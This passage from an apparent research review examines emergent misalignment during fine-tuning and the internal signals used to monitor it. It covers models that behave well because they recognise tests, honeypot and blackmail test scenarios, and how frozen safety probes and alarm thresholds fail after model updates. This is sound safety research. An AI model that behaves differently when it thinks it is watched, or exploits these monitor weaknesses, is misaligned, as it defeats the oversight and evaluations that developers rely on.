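Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in a workshop study also called *Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an earlier symptom. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with different amounts of misaligned content, and scored hallucination and malice every two steps. With medical data, they report that hallucination preceded malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. But hallucination rose from step 2, and they date the start of malice to steps 14 to 16, so the onsets were about 12 to 14 steps apart and the longer figure can't be the gap between them.

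Hallucination would also be a poor early warning of malice. Training on the medical data teaches the model to state falsehoods, so early hallucination may only show that it is learning the task. With mathematical data, hallucination scores passed 60 out of 100 while malice stayed near zero, so a warning based on hallucination would have been a false alarm.

A study by Lukas Arnold and Johannes Lörch suggests why a turn in the weights might not coincide with misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch divided the overall change in behaviour into parts and found that alignment made up about 3% of it and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Truong adds that the behavioural shift came well after the peak in the gradient norm. If this account is right, we should expect a gap between a turn and the rise in misalignment. But if any later rise counted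 as a match, the claim that the two are linked would be almost impossible to refute, so a useful test would have to predict the length of the delay in advance.

### Persona directions that exist beforehand

Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having the model read identical answers attributed to a reckless or a cautious speaker. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning.

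The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training data, so it may have blocked the model's ability to play bad characters in general. Still, the directions were present from the start, so fine-tuning could produce misalignment by moving activations further along them, gradually or suddenly, without having to create them at a particular step.

Runjin Chen and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the shift along a persona vector predicted how much of the trait a model showed after fine-tuning, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also notes. Nadaf adds that undesirable traits tended to move together, so a shift along the "evil" vector doesn't identify which trait has changed. Chen's study also doesn't establish whether the shift or the change in behaviour comes first.

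Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a similar signal in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, rose in every misaligned model and in none of the aligned ones they compared. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that another feature, which seems to represent the helpful assistant, fell the most in misaligned models, and that steering it back up reduced misalignment to below 1%.

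The "toxic persona" feature is the best-known candidate for an early warning of misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, although the models gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Because the experiment compared fully trained models, it doesn't show that the feature becomes active before misalignment appears during a single training run. A model trained on the 5% mixture may never become misaligned, in which case an alarm based on the feature would have detected the bad data but wrongly predicted misalignment.

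### Does any internal signal come first?

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before fine-tuning them. They kept these directions fixed, like frozen probes, and measured every ten training steps how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each one.

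Nghiem and colleagues then trained a separate monitor for each model to convert the seven movements into an estimated misalignment rate. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its measured rate exceeded 6%. They trained the monitors on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three others.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
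| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the adapter's weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The advantage of the seven directions depends on how the monitor combines them. The figures in the first row come from a random forest, which can use complicated thresholds. With a simple linear formula, the same directions reached an AUROC of 0.936, no better than the single persona vector.

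A matched control shows that the monitor detects more than the amount of training. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

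However, the monitor gave little early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The monitor is mainly useful because it can identify, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

The monitors were unlikely to give much advance warning, because each was trained to estimate the misalignment rate of the current checkpoint. A perfect monitor would raise the alarm exactly when that rate crossed the threshold. All five of the activation monitor's false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, which suggests that the activations may hold some advance information. Training a monitor to predict the misalignment rate 20 or 50 steps ahead would be a fairer test. This would also require checkpoints less than ten steps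 apart, since many of these changes happen quickly.

Nadaf tried to forecast misalignment from the first training step. For each test prompt, Nadaf calculated how strongly that step pushed the model from an aligned answer towards a misaligned one. This predicted later movement well, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 across prompts as late as step 375. But it mostly identified prompts whose answers were easy to move in general. Insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material gave nearly the same pattern, and ordinary chat data pushed slightly harder towards misaligned answers than insecure code did. The method can therefore predict which prompts' answers will shift without predicting whether the model will become misaligned.

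A working monitor may also fail when the model or the training changes. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors from the smaller models to Qwen 14B, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training updated all the weights. Monitors trained on well-behaved starting models also failed when the starting model was already misaligned.

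Training against an internal signal can also fail to prevent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes penalising the features associated with misalignment during fine-tuning. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned despite it as training continued. Chen and colleagues had a similar failure when they penalised movement along a persona vector, and concluded that the model had come to represent the trait along other directions. A developer who uses a direction to restrain training therefore needs a different signal, or a behavioural test, to check whether it worked.

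## Representations of being tested, compared across post-training

A model may recognise a behavioural test and behave well only because it is being tested. If bad behaviour becomes less frequent over a training run, the model may have become safer, or it may be recognising the tests more often.

Suppose a model recognises a share w of the test scenarios and never misbehaves in those, while in the rest it misbehaves at rate u. The measured rate is

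R = (1 − w) · u

If w is 30% and u is 10% at an early checkpoint, R is 7%. R falls to 2% if w rises to 80% and u stays the same, or if u drops to about 2.9% and w stays the same. Only the second change makes the model safer when nobody is testing it, but both produce the same score.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on several alignment measures compared with Sonnet 4.6, and also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. To find out how much of such an improvement comes from the model recognizing tests, researchers need to look inside the model at more than one checkpoint. Anthropic did this for an earlier model in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), its report on the tests it ran before release.

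### Which features grew

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. Researchers used the same kind of tool to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Each feature is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers name it based on the text that activates it most and the output tokens it makes more likely.

Anthropic trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint. For each of several sets of prompts, it ranked the features by how much their average activation rose between the two checkpoints. The "synthetic honeypots" are invented scenarios that tempt the model, working as an agent, into misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. The table gives the ranks of four features that stood out, with a dash for those outside the top ten.

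| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot ranks are the best evidence, because Anthropic measured those activations on the prompts alone. For the other three sets, Anthropic included the model's answers, so the features may have activated partly on the model's remarks about a test. Only two of the four features ranked in the top ten on the honeypots, and neither is specifically about tests. One activates on false statements and made-up terms, and the other on boilerplate and placeholder text.

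As controls, Anthropic ran the same comparison on pretraining documents and on ordinary chat questions. Features hardly changed on the pretraining documents. The changes on the chat questions were large, but mostly in features for chat formatting. The growth in the "fake" features was therefore not a general effect on all text. But neither control set consisted of text that looks artificial but isn't a test.

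The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. The model may have learned to recognise this kind of scenario during post-training, and its features could have changed less on new kinds of tests. Anthropic suspects that its expanded harmlessness training contributed to the model's talk about being tested, but the comparison can't confirm this because the two checkpoints differ by all the training between them.

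The same autoencoder was applied to several checkpoints, so, like a frozen probe, it may not fit all of them. Anthropic found that it reconstructed activations about equally well at other checkpoints, which makes a general breakdown unlikely. A single feature could still have changed its meaning, for example if another representation had rotated towards it. Examining the texts that most activate each feature at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

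A second comparison used the models' outputs instead of their activations. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between two models by sampling from

amplified logits = new + α(new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and setting α = 1 doubles the change from the old model. On the honeypots, amplification made the model mention tests more often and earlier in its answer. Training had evidently pushed the model toward mentioning tests even in some cases where it normally didn't. The method also amplifies every other change, and it made the model blunter.

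From Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5, the tendency to mention being tested may have grown much more than the ability to recognise a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that a checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when asked to sort scenarios into tests and real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors.

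### What suppressing the features did

To measure the effect on behaviour, Anthropic subtracted 14 suspected test-awareness vectors from the activations at every token while the model answered. Four were the features above, six were other features related to fiction, simulation or tests, and four were differences between paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

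| Test set | Mentions of a test, unmodified model | Misconduct, unmodified model | Misconduct, vectors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less. Ten random features of the same length had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misconduct, so the size of the intervention alone does not explain the result. Zero cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the smaller increases are weak evidence. A rate of 8% or 9% is harder to dismiss, although it is the highest of 14 results.

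The random features are a weaker control for the paired-sentence vectors, which had different lengths. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a better control, using vectors made from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing these vectors also reduced mentions of tests and increased misaligned behaviour. The effects were generally smaller than those of the real vectors, but one control vector reduced mentions of tests about as much. Some of the paired-sentence vectors' effects in Sonnet 4.5 may also have come from steering itself rather than from what the vectors represent.

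For a study of training, the most informative experiment is the one repeated on an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5. That checkpoint mentioned tests less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly even without steering. Suppression with almost every vector reduced its mentions of tests to zero. It also raised misbehavior more than in the final model, and the rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4 (about 11%). Anthropic concludes that test awareness accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on test awareness.

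This conclusion is plausible, but suppression evidently worked less completely on the final model, which could make that model look safer than it is. Suppose u is 10% at both checkpoints. If suppression cuts w from 30% to zero in the early model, R becomes 10%. If it cuts w only from 80% to 40% in the final model, R becomes 6%, and the final model would seem to have improved although u never changed. A fairer comparison would use steering strengths that leave equally many mentions of a test at both checkpoints.

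Other evidence for a real improvement doesn't depend on steering strength. The final model committed no financial crimes, even though it mentioned a test in only 10% of those scenarios. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points to improvements in parts of the evaluation where the model couldn't know it was being tested, because an identical situation could arise in ordinary use. Two features that represent harmful or misaligned AI characters also became less active on the honeypot-style tests over post-training.

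Anthropic also tested whether the four features predict behaviour without steering. It sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from the early checkpoint, because the final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough answers that did not. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features separated good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance, and their activations on the prompt alone were even less predictive. The features therefore explain little of the variation in behaviour at that checkpoint. They could still explain more of the change in behaviour between checkpoints if their activations grew a lot.

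A direct test would lower each feature in the final model to its average level in the early model. If this brought back the early rate of misconduct, test awareness would account for most of the improvement. Anthropic instead tuned the strength of the intervention to produce the largest effect that left the model coherent, which shows how much the features can affect behavior but not how much their growth changed it.

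### Mentioning a test and acting on it

Many studies measure a model's awareness of being tested by whether it mentions a test, because such mentions are easy to count. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models has …* reports that, in eight open models that reason before answering, adding these mentions to the reasoning or removing them changed the distribution of answers only a little.

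A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of whether it recognises a test, because the model can act on a suspicion that it doesn't write down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints to Python code more often when the context looked like an evaluation. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, and the gap in type-hint use between the two contexts was still 7.0%. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the result shows that a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, but not how often this happens.

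Trends in internal recognition would therefore be useful, but two of Anthropic's later analyses don't provide them. One covers Opus 4.8, and the other covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two models with the same weights that share a *System Card* (Anthropic, September 2026). Each analysis measured internal test awareness at a single early checkpoint. The closest data to a trend come from tens of thousands of episodes sampled across Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, and in about 5% of episodes the descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. This figure is an average over training, so it can't show whether such awareness grew, and Anthropic doesn't yet trust the method to give precise rates.

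### Mentions of tests across Olmo 3's stages

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) follows an open model stage by stage, which Anthropic's two checkpoints don't allow, but it examines only what the model writes. The study gave checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Think version 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and a language model judged whether the checkpoint's reasoning mentioned a possible test.

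Mentions of being tested were rare in pretraining, appearing in about 1.2% of coherent reasoning traces even at the last checkpoint examined. They were already common early in SFT, declined mildly during it, and dropped sharply after DPO. They rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average between steps 50 and 2,300.

Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 gives unusually well-controlled evidence that mentions of tests increase during reinforcement learning. The two models share the same base model and the same data at every stage. They differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentions tests nearly twice as often. OpenAI also found that o3's reasoning about the situation itself increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, so safety training is not the only possible source of such reasoning.

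For SFT, the likely cause is the data. On 6,735 safety prompts that the SFT and DPO datasets share, 21% of the SFT responses mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones. The study suggests that DPO lowered the rate because 8% is less than 21%. A reader objected in a comment below the post that DPO trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, so this data should have made mentions more frequent. The objection is sound, and the drop at DPO remains unexplained. It may come from something that accompanies mentions of tests, such as a style of reasoning. The datasets are also labeled for the 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the checkpoints are from the larger one.

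The effect on refusal is less clear. When the study compared answers that mentioned a test with answers to the same question that didn't, the difference in refusal seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied widely between checkpoints. Comparing answers to the same question is the right method, since questions that sound like tests may also be ones that any model would refuse. However, the judge also counted remarks such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which express suspicion of a trick by the user rather than of a formal evaluation. A model that is better at spotting jailbreaks would make more of these remarks.

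### Test awareness or sensitivity to artificial text

The features in Sonnet 4.5 are similarly ambiguous. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or it may react more strongly to any text that looks made up. If it only reacts to artificial text, more realistic tests would solve much of the problem, but a model that infers the purpose of a scenario could recognise realistic tests as well.

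Separating the two requires prompts in which the appearance of the text and its purpose vary independently. If a feature grows between two checkpoints, the explanations predict growth on different prompts:

| Prompts | Test awareness grew | Sensitivity to artificial text grew |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial-looking test | growth | growth |
| Realistic test | growth | no growth |
| Artificial-looking text in real use | no growth | growth |
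| Ordinary real use | no growth | no growth |

Anthropic's honeypots belong in the first row, and its ordinary chat questions are closest to the last. The predictions agree in those two rows, so tests from the middle rows are needed to distinguish between them. The realistic tests could be audits built from real coding sessions, which activated the test-awareness vectors in Opus 4.8 less than other audits did. The artificial-looking text could come from templates, spam and automated messages that a user really wants processed.

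*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a probe trained in the usual way misclassified as tests over 94% of prompts that combined a benchmark's format with a real-use context, at every layer examined. It also missed casually worded tests. When the training prompts varied format and context separately, the probe classified prompts by context. Applying a probe trained the second way to both Sonnet 4.5 checkpoints would give a cleaner trend than the "fake or suspicious content" feature can.

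A two-way design may still be too simple. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. For example, a realistic set of company emails can contain an implausibly convenient chance to destroy evidence. The realistic tests would therefore need to include both plausible and implausible opportunities to misbehave.

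Any growth should also be compared with growth in contrasts unrelated to tests. In an informal analysis, bigsnarfdude (2026) measured how far apart a model represented paired prompts before and after post-training. The distance between emergency and neutral wording grew 2.76-fold, but the distance for an unrelated contrast about transit grew 4.09-fold. Post-training had enlarged differences between texts in general, so the first increase could not be taken as a safety-related change. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds two baselines that take little compute, classifiers that use only prompt length or only special tokens, and these could also be run at every checkpoint.

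Finally, the vector has to predict test-related behaviour on prompts unlike those used to compute it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict when a specially trained model would emit a marker associated with test awareness. Four directions computed from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, which is close to chance. The best trained probe reached only 0.661. If a direction fails this check at one checkpoint, comparing it with another checkpoint can't show whether test awareness grew.

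## What happens to a fixed safety probe when the model is updated

When Anthropic applied one autoencoder to several checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5, it had to check that the autoencoder still fitted them. Developers who monitor a released model with a probe have the same problem, because they train the probe once, for example to flag harmful requests, and then compress the model, fine-tune it or replace it with a newer version. Duan measured how often the old probe fails after such updates, and whether the information it relied on is lost or only encoded differently. The answer also matters for the earlier cases, in which safety directions often rotated between checkpoints.

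### Four probes and twelve updates

Duan trained four kinds of linear probe on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The first three detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations in matched templates, and personal information, respectively. The fourth, the refusal probe, separated the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe prompts that resemble them. It is closer to a second harmfulness probe, because its labels mark which prompts a model should refuse rather than which ones these models refused.

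Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA adapters, trained respectively on general instructions, safety examples and the removal of private data, and three were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on a 4-bit model. With six layers and five random subsets of the probe's training data, this gave 2,880 planned combinations. Duan measured 2,520 of them, because three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen.

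In each cell, Duan compared the frozen probe's AUROC on the same test prompts before and after the update. Duan called a fall of at least 0.05 a "big drop" and a final AUROC below 0.70 an operational failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
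| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast held at cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, with big drops in less than 7% of cases after quantization and more than 35% after every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs and so mostly preserve its activations, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

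The evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests. All the fine-tuning results come from four adapters per model, since merged and unmerged versions of an adapter make the same change to the weights. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, more than half the typical loss from LoRA. The difference between fine-tuning and quantization probably holds, but the ranking of LoRA and QLoRA is less certain.

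### Why private-data probes lost the most

Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for the private-data probe, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. The ceiling on AUROC explains part of this gap, since the refusal probe started at a median of 0.993 and the private-data probe at 0.848. If the classes form round clouds, a rotation of 36 degrees lowers the private-data probe's AUROC by 0.05, but the same drop takes 50 degrees for the refusal probe. The private-data probe still seems more fragile after allowing for this, because its median loss corresponds to a rotation of roughly 47 degrees, compared with roughly 24 for the refusal probe.

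Duan suggests that the private-data probe degraded because it detects a narrow detail, whether a text contains a phone number. The model may store this detail in directions along which activations vary little, which fine-tuning could easily disturb. This explanation fits the results better than Duan's other suggestion, that the privacy adapters damaged the probe by retraining the behaviour it monitors. In the repair experiments, the probe lost between 0.13 and 0.15 after each of three updates, at least one of which concerned safety rather than privacy, and the refusal probe held up well despite the safety adapters. Probes for other narrow details, such as whether a text contains a date, would test whether such details are more easily disturbed.

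In 12 cells, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Persona vectors are also computed from responses, so they may drift faster than directions computed from prompts.

Duan used information available before the update, such as the layer and the distance between the classes, to partly predict which probes would fail. For kinds of update not in the predictor's training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, its advantage over the table was only 0.03.

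### Moved or erased

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the information had moved or vanished. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if the old probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe with this recovery would score 0.898. So the distinction was still linearly readable in most of these cells.

Refitting is weaker evidence that the old representation survived, because a new probe can learn a different cue, such as the wording of the prompts. A realignment map gives better evidence because it keeps the old probe. If h is the frozen probe, A is the map and φ′(x) is the updated model's activation for prompt x, the repaired score is

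score(x) = h(A φ′(x))

In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair and the map repaired all 111 others.

Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the best label-free repairs returned two of the probes to about their original AUROC or slightly above it. The private-data probe reached between 0.853 and 0.861 (0.855 before the update), and the harmfulness probe reached between 0.954 and 0.958 (0.951 before). Duan fitted only one map for each model, update and layer, so the same matrix had to work for all four probes. This suggests that much of the change was common to the whole activation space, like the shared drift in Olmo 3.

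Maps don't always work this well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, an anonymous study, tested frozen probes on Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appeared after SFT. Maps closed much of this gap, but sometimes did worse than the frozen probe alone.

Together, the three kinds of probe narrow down what happened:

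| Frozen probe | Frozen probe with map | Refit probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | the old direction still separates the classes |
| fails | works | works | the information moved |
| fails | fails | works | the map is inadequate, or the new probe uses another cue |
| fails | fails | fails | the information is no longer linearly readable |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more extreme example of the second row. In small models still in training, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) restored their original performance in all nine cases. Only three of these cases seem to compare checkpoints of one run, while the other six compare models trained from different random seeds.

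Dingeto also tested how complicated the map had to be. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Nearly full recovery required a map that also stretched or sheared the space, in 16 to 64 dimensions. These results cover three cases, only one of which involves a later checkpoint of the same model, so the proportions may differ for larger models or other stages of training.

The same paper has examples of the last row. When Dingeto trained a model to make its activations resemble reconstructions from written descriptions of them, refit probes also lost accuracy. The model predicted text no worse than before, so the loss could not be detected from its ordinary performance.

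In another experiment, extra training had made certain words in the preceding text easy to read from the activations of Pythia 160M. After 250 steps of ordinary training, refit probes' accuracy at identifying which of 64 such words had appeared had fallen from 99% to 32%. By step 2,000 it was 17%, close to the accuracy for a model that never had the extra training. Further training can therefore remove information as well as change how it is represented, perhaps especially information that is of little use to the model.

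*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations of fixed anchor inputs, which avoids the need to fit a map. If an update rotates the whole space, the anchors rotate too and the similarities stay the same, but stretching the space would change them. Probes that use these similarities kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes did, though they can still fail even when the new model encodes the property.

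### What a falling cosine can mean

Dingeto's and Duan's results suggest that a direction can rotate a lot while the information stays intact. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured this rotation and the probe's performance together. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest prompts in four Qwen and Llama base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the official chat version and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

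The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety direction.

The probes even kept more separation than the angle implied. For a probe with coefficients w, the separation between the classes is

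D = (w · r) / s

where r is the difference between the class means and s is the spread of the probe's scores within a class. If r turns in a direction perpendicular to w, then w·r doesn't change, although the cosine between the old and new r falls. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, whereas the angles predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory, and it did not hold consistently in the chat models.

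These results look much better than Duan's, and the choice of data may be one reason. Duan's most stable probe also came from XSTest. Yet Bakker and Louizos, as cited in the operating-point study, found that standard probes on XSTest lost an average of 5 to 10 points across layers after fine-tuning on refusals. The choice of layer probably also matters. Tsatsos selected layers where the classes separated well, while Duan used six fixed layers. In the operating-point study, AUROC changed by at most 0.006 at the selected layer but fell by up to 0.106 at others.

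A falling cosine between the safety directions of two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model's alignment has changed. The change needs to be compared with the change in unrelated directions. Olmo 3's moral directions turned 40 degrees at SFT, only slightly more than Tsatsos found for directions of all kinds. The refusal direction turned 81 degrees, which is far more, though the models, prompts and token positions differed. The neutral-text map proposed for Olmo 3's harmfulness directions would be a better check because it removes the movement that all directions share.

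Stretching also changes the angle between two directions in the same checkpoint. Suppose the harm direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. If training stretches the second axis threefold, the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 3), and their cosine falls to 0.32. The activations still contain the same information, so a falling cosine between harm and refusal doesn't by itself show that the model has separated the two.

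A high cosine or a working probe can wrongly suggest that an update left the model's safety behavior intact. Varshney found that 8-bit quantization caused no detectable rotation of the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. At 4 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965. Two estimates of the 4-bit direction, each from a separate half of the data, had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, so the direction had turned slightly more than noise would explain. But Varshney also cites a study by Sahil Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantization reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points, and probes were poor at detecting the damage.

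A probe stops being an independent measure once developers train the model against it, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found with frozen probes.

### A fixed threshold can fail while AUROC holds

AUROC also doesn't account for a monitor's alarm threshold. In their November 2026 operating-point study, Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim measured how much this matters. They set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated models. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates between public checkpoints, testing two of the updates on two datasets.

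In the worst case, updating the Mistral 7B base model to its first Instruct version raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. A later update, from Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, nearly eliminated false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 probes had failed by Duan's criteria.

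A uniform shift in the scores, like the one Varshney simulated, can produce such a result. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the probe flags 15% of benign prompts.

Real updates change the spread of the scores too. Shire and Kim modelled both changes by converting each old benign score x to

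x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values afterwards. In the second phase of the study, this reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, while a shift alone did so in 46. The formula uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the change but can't forecast it.

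Five of the comparisons follow post-training step by step. For each step, Shire and Kim trained the probe and set the threshold on the earlier checkpoint.

| Step | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
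| Tulu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The jump at SFT coincided with a change in input format, since OLMo 2's base model received plain text and its SFT version received the chat template. When Shire and Kim used the last token of the prompt instead of an average over tokens, the false-alarm rate at this step stayed within a factor of two. That test also allowed a different layer, so it doesn't show that the template caused the jump. Running both checkpoints on the same plain text would be more informative.

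The training data can also affect how well the threshold works, even when the format stays the same. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety conversations. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after training on the general instructions and 21 times its target after training on the safety conversations. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is large.

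Realignment doesn't reliably fix a probe's threshold. With a ridge map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which can't stretch the space, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. The ridge map's penalty on large entries may compress the scores, which would greatly affect results at a fixed threshold while barely affecting the ranking.

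Resetting the threshold worked better. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, the false alarm rate on other prompts was then 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate, because detection depends on how well the updated model separates harmful from benign prompts. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will receive and be safe from tampering. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe detected less than 2% of harmful requests.

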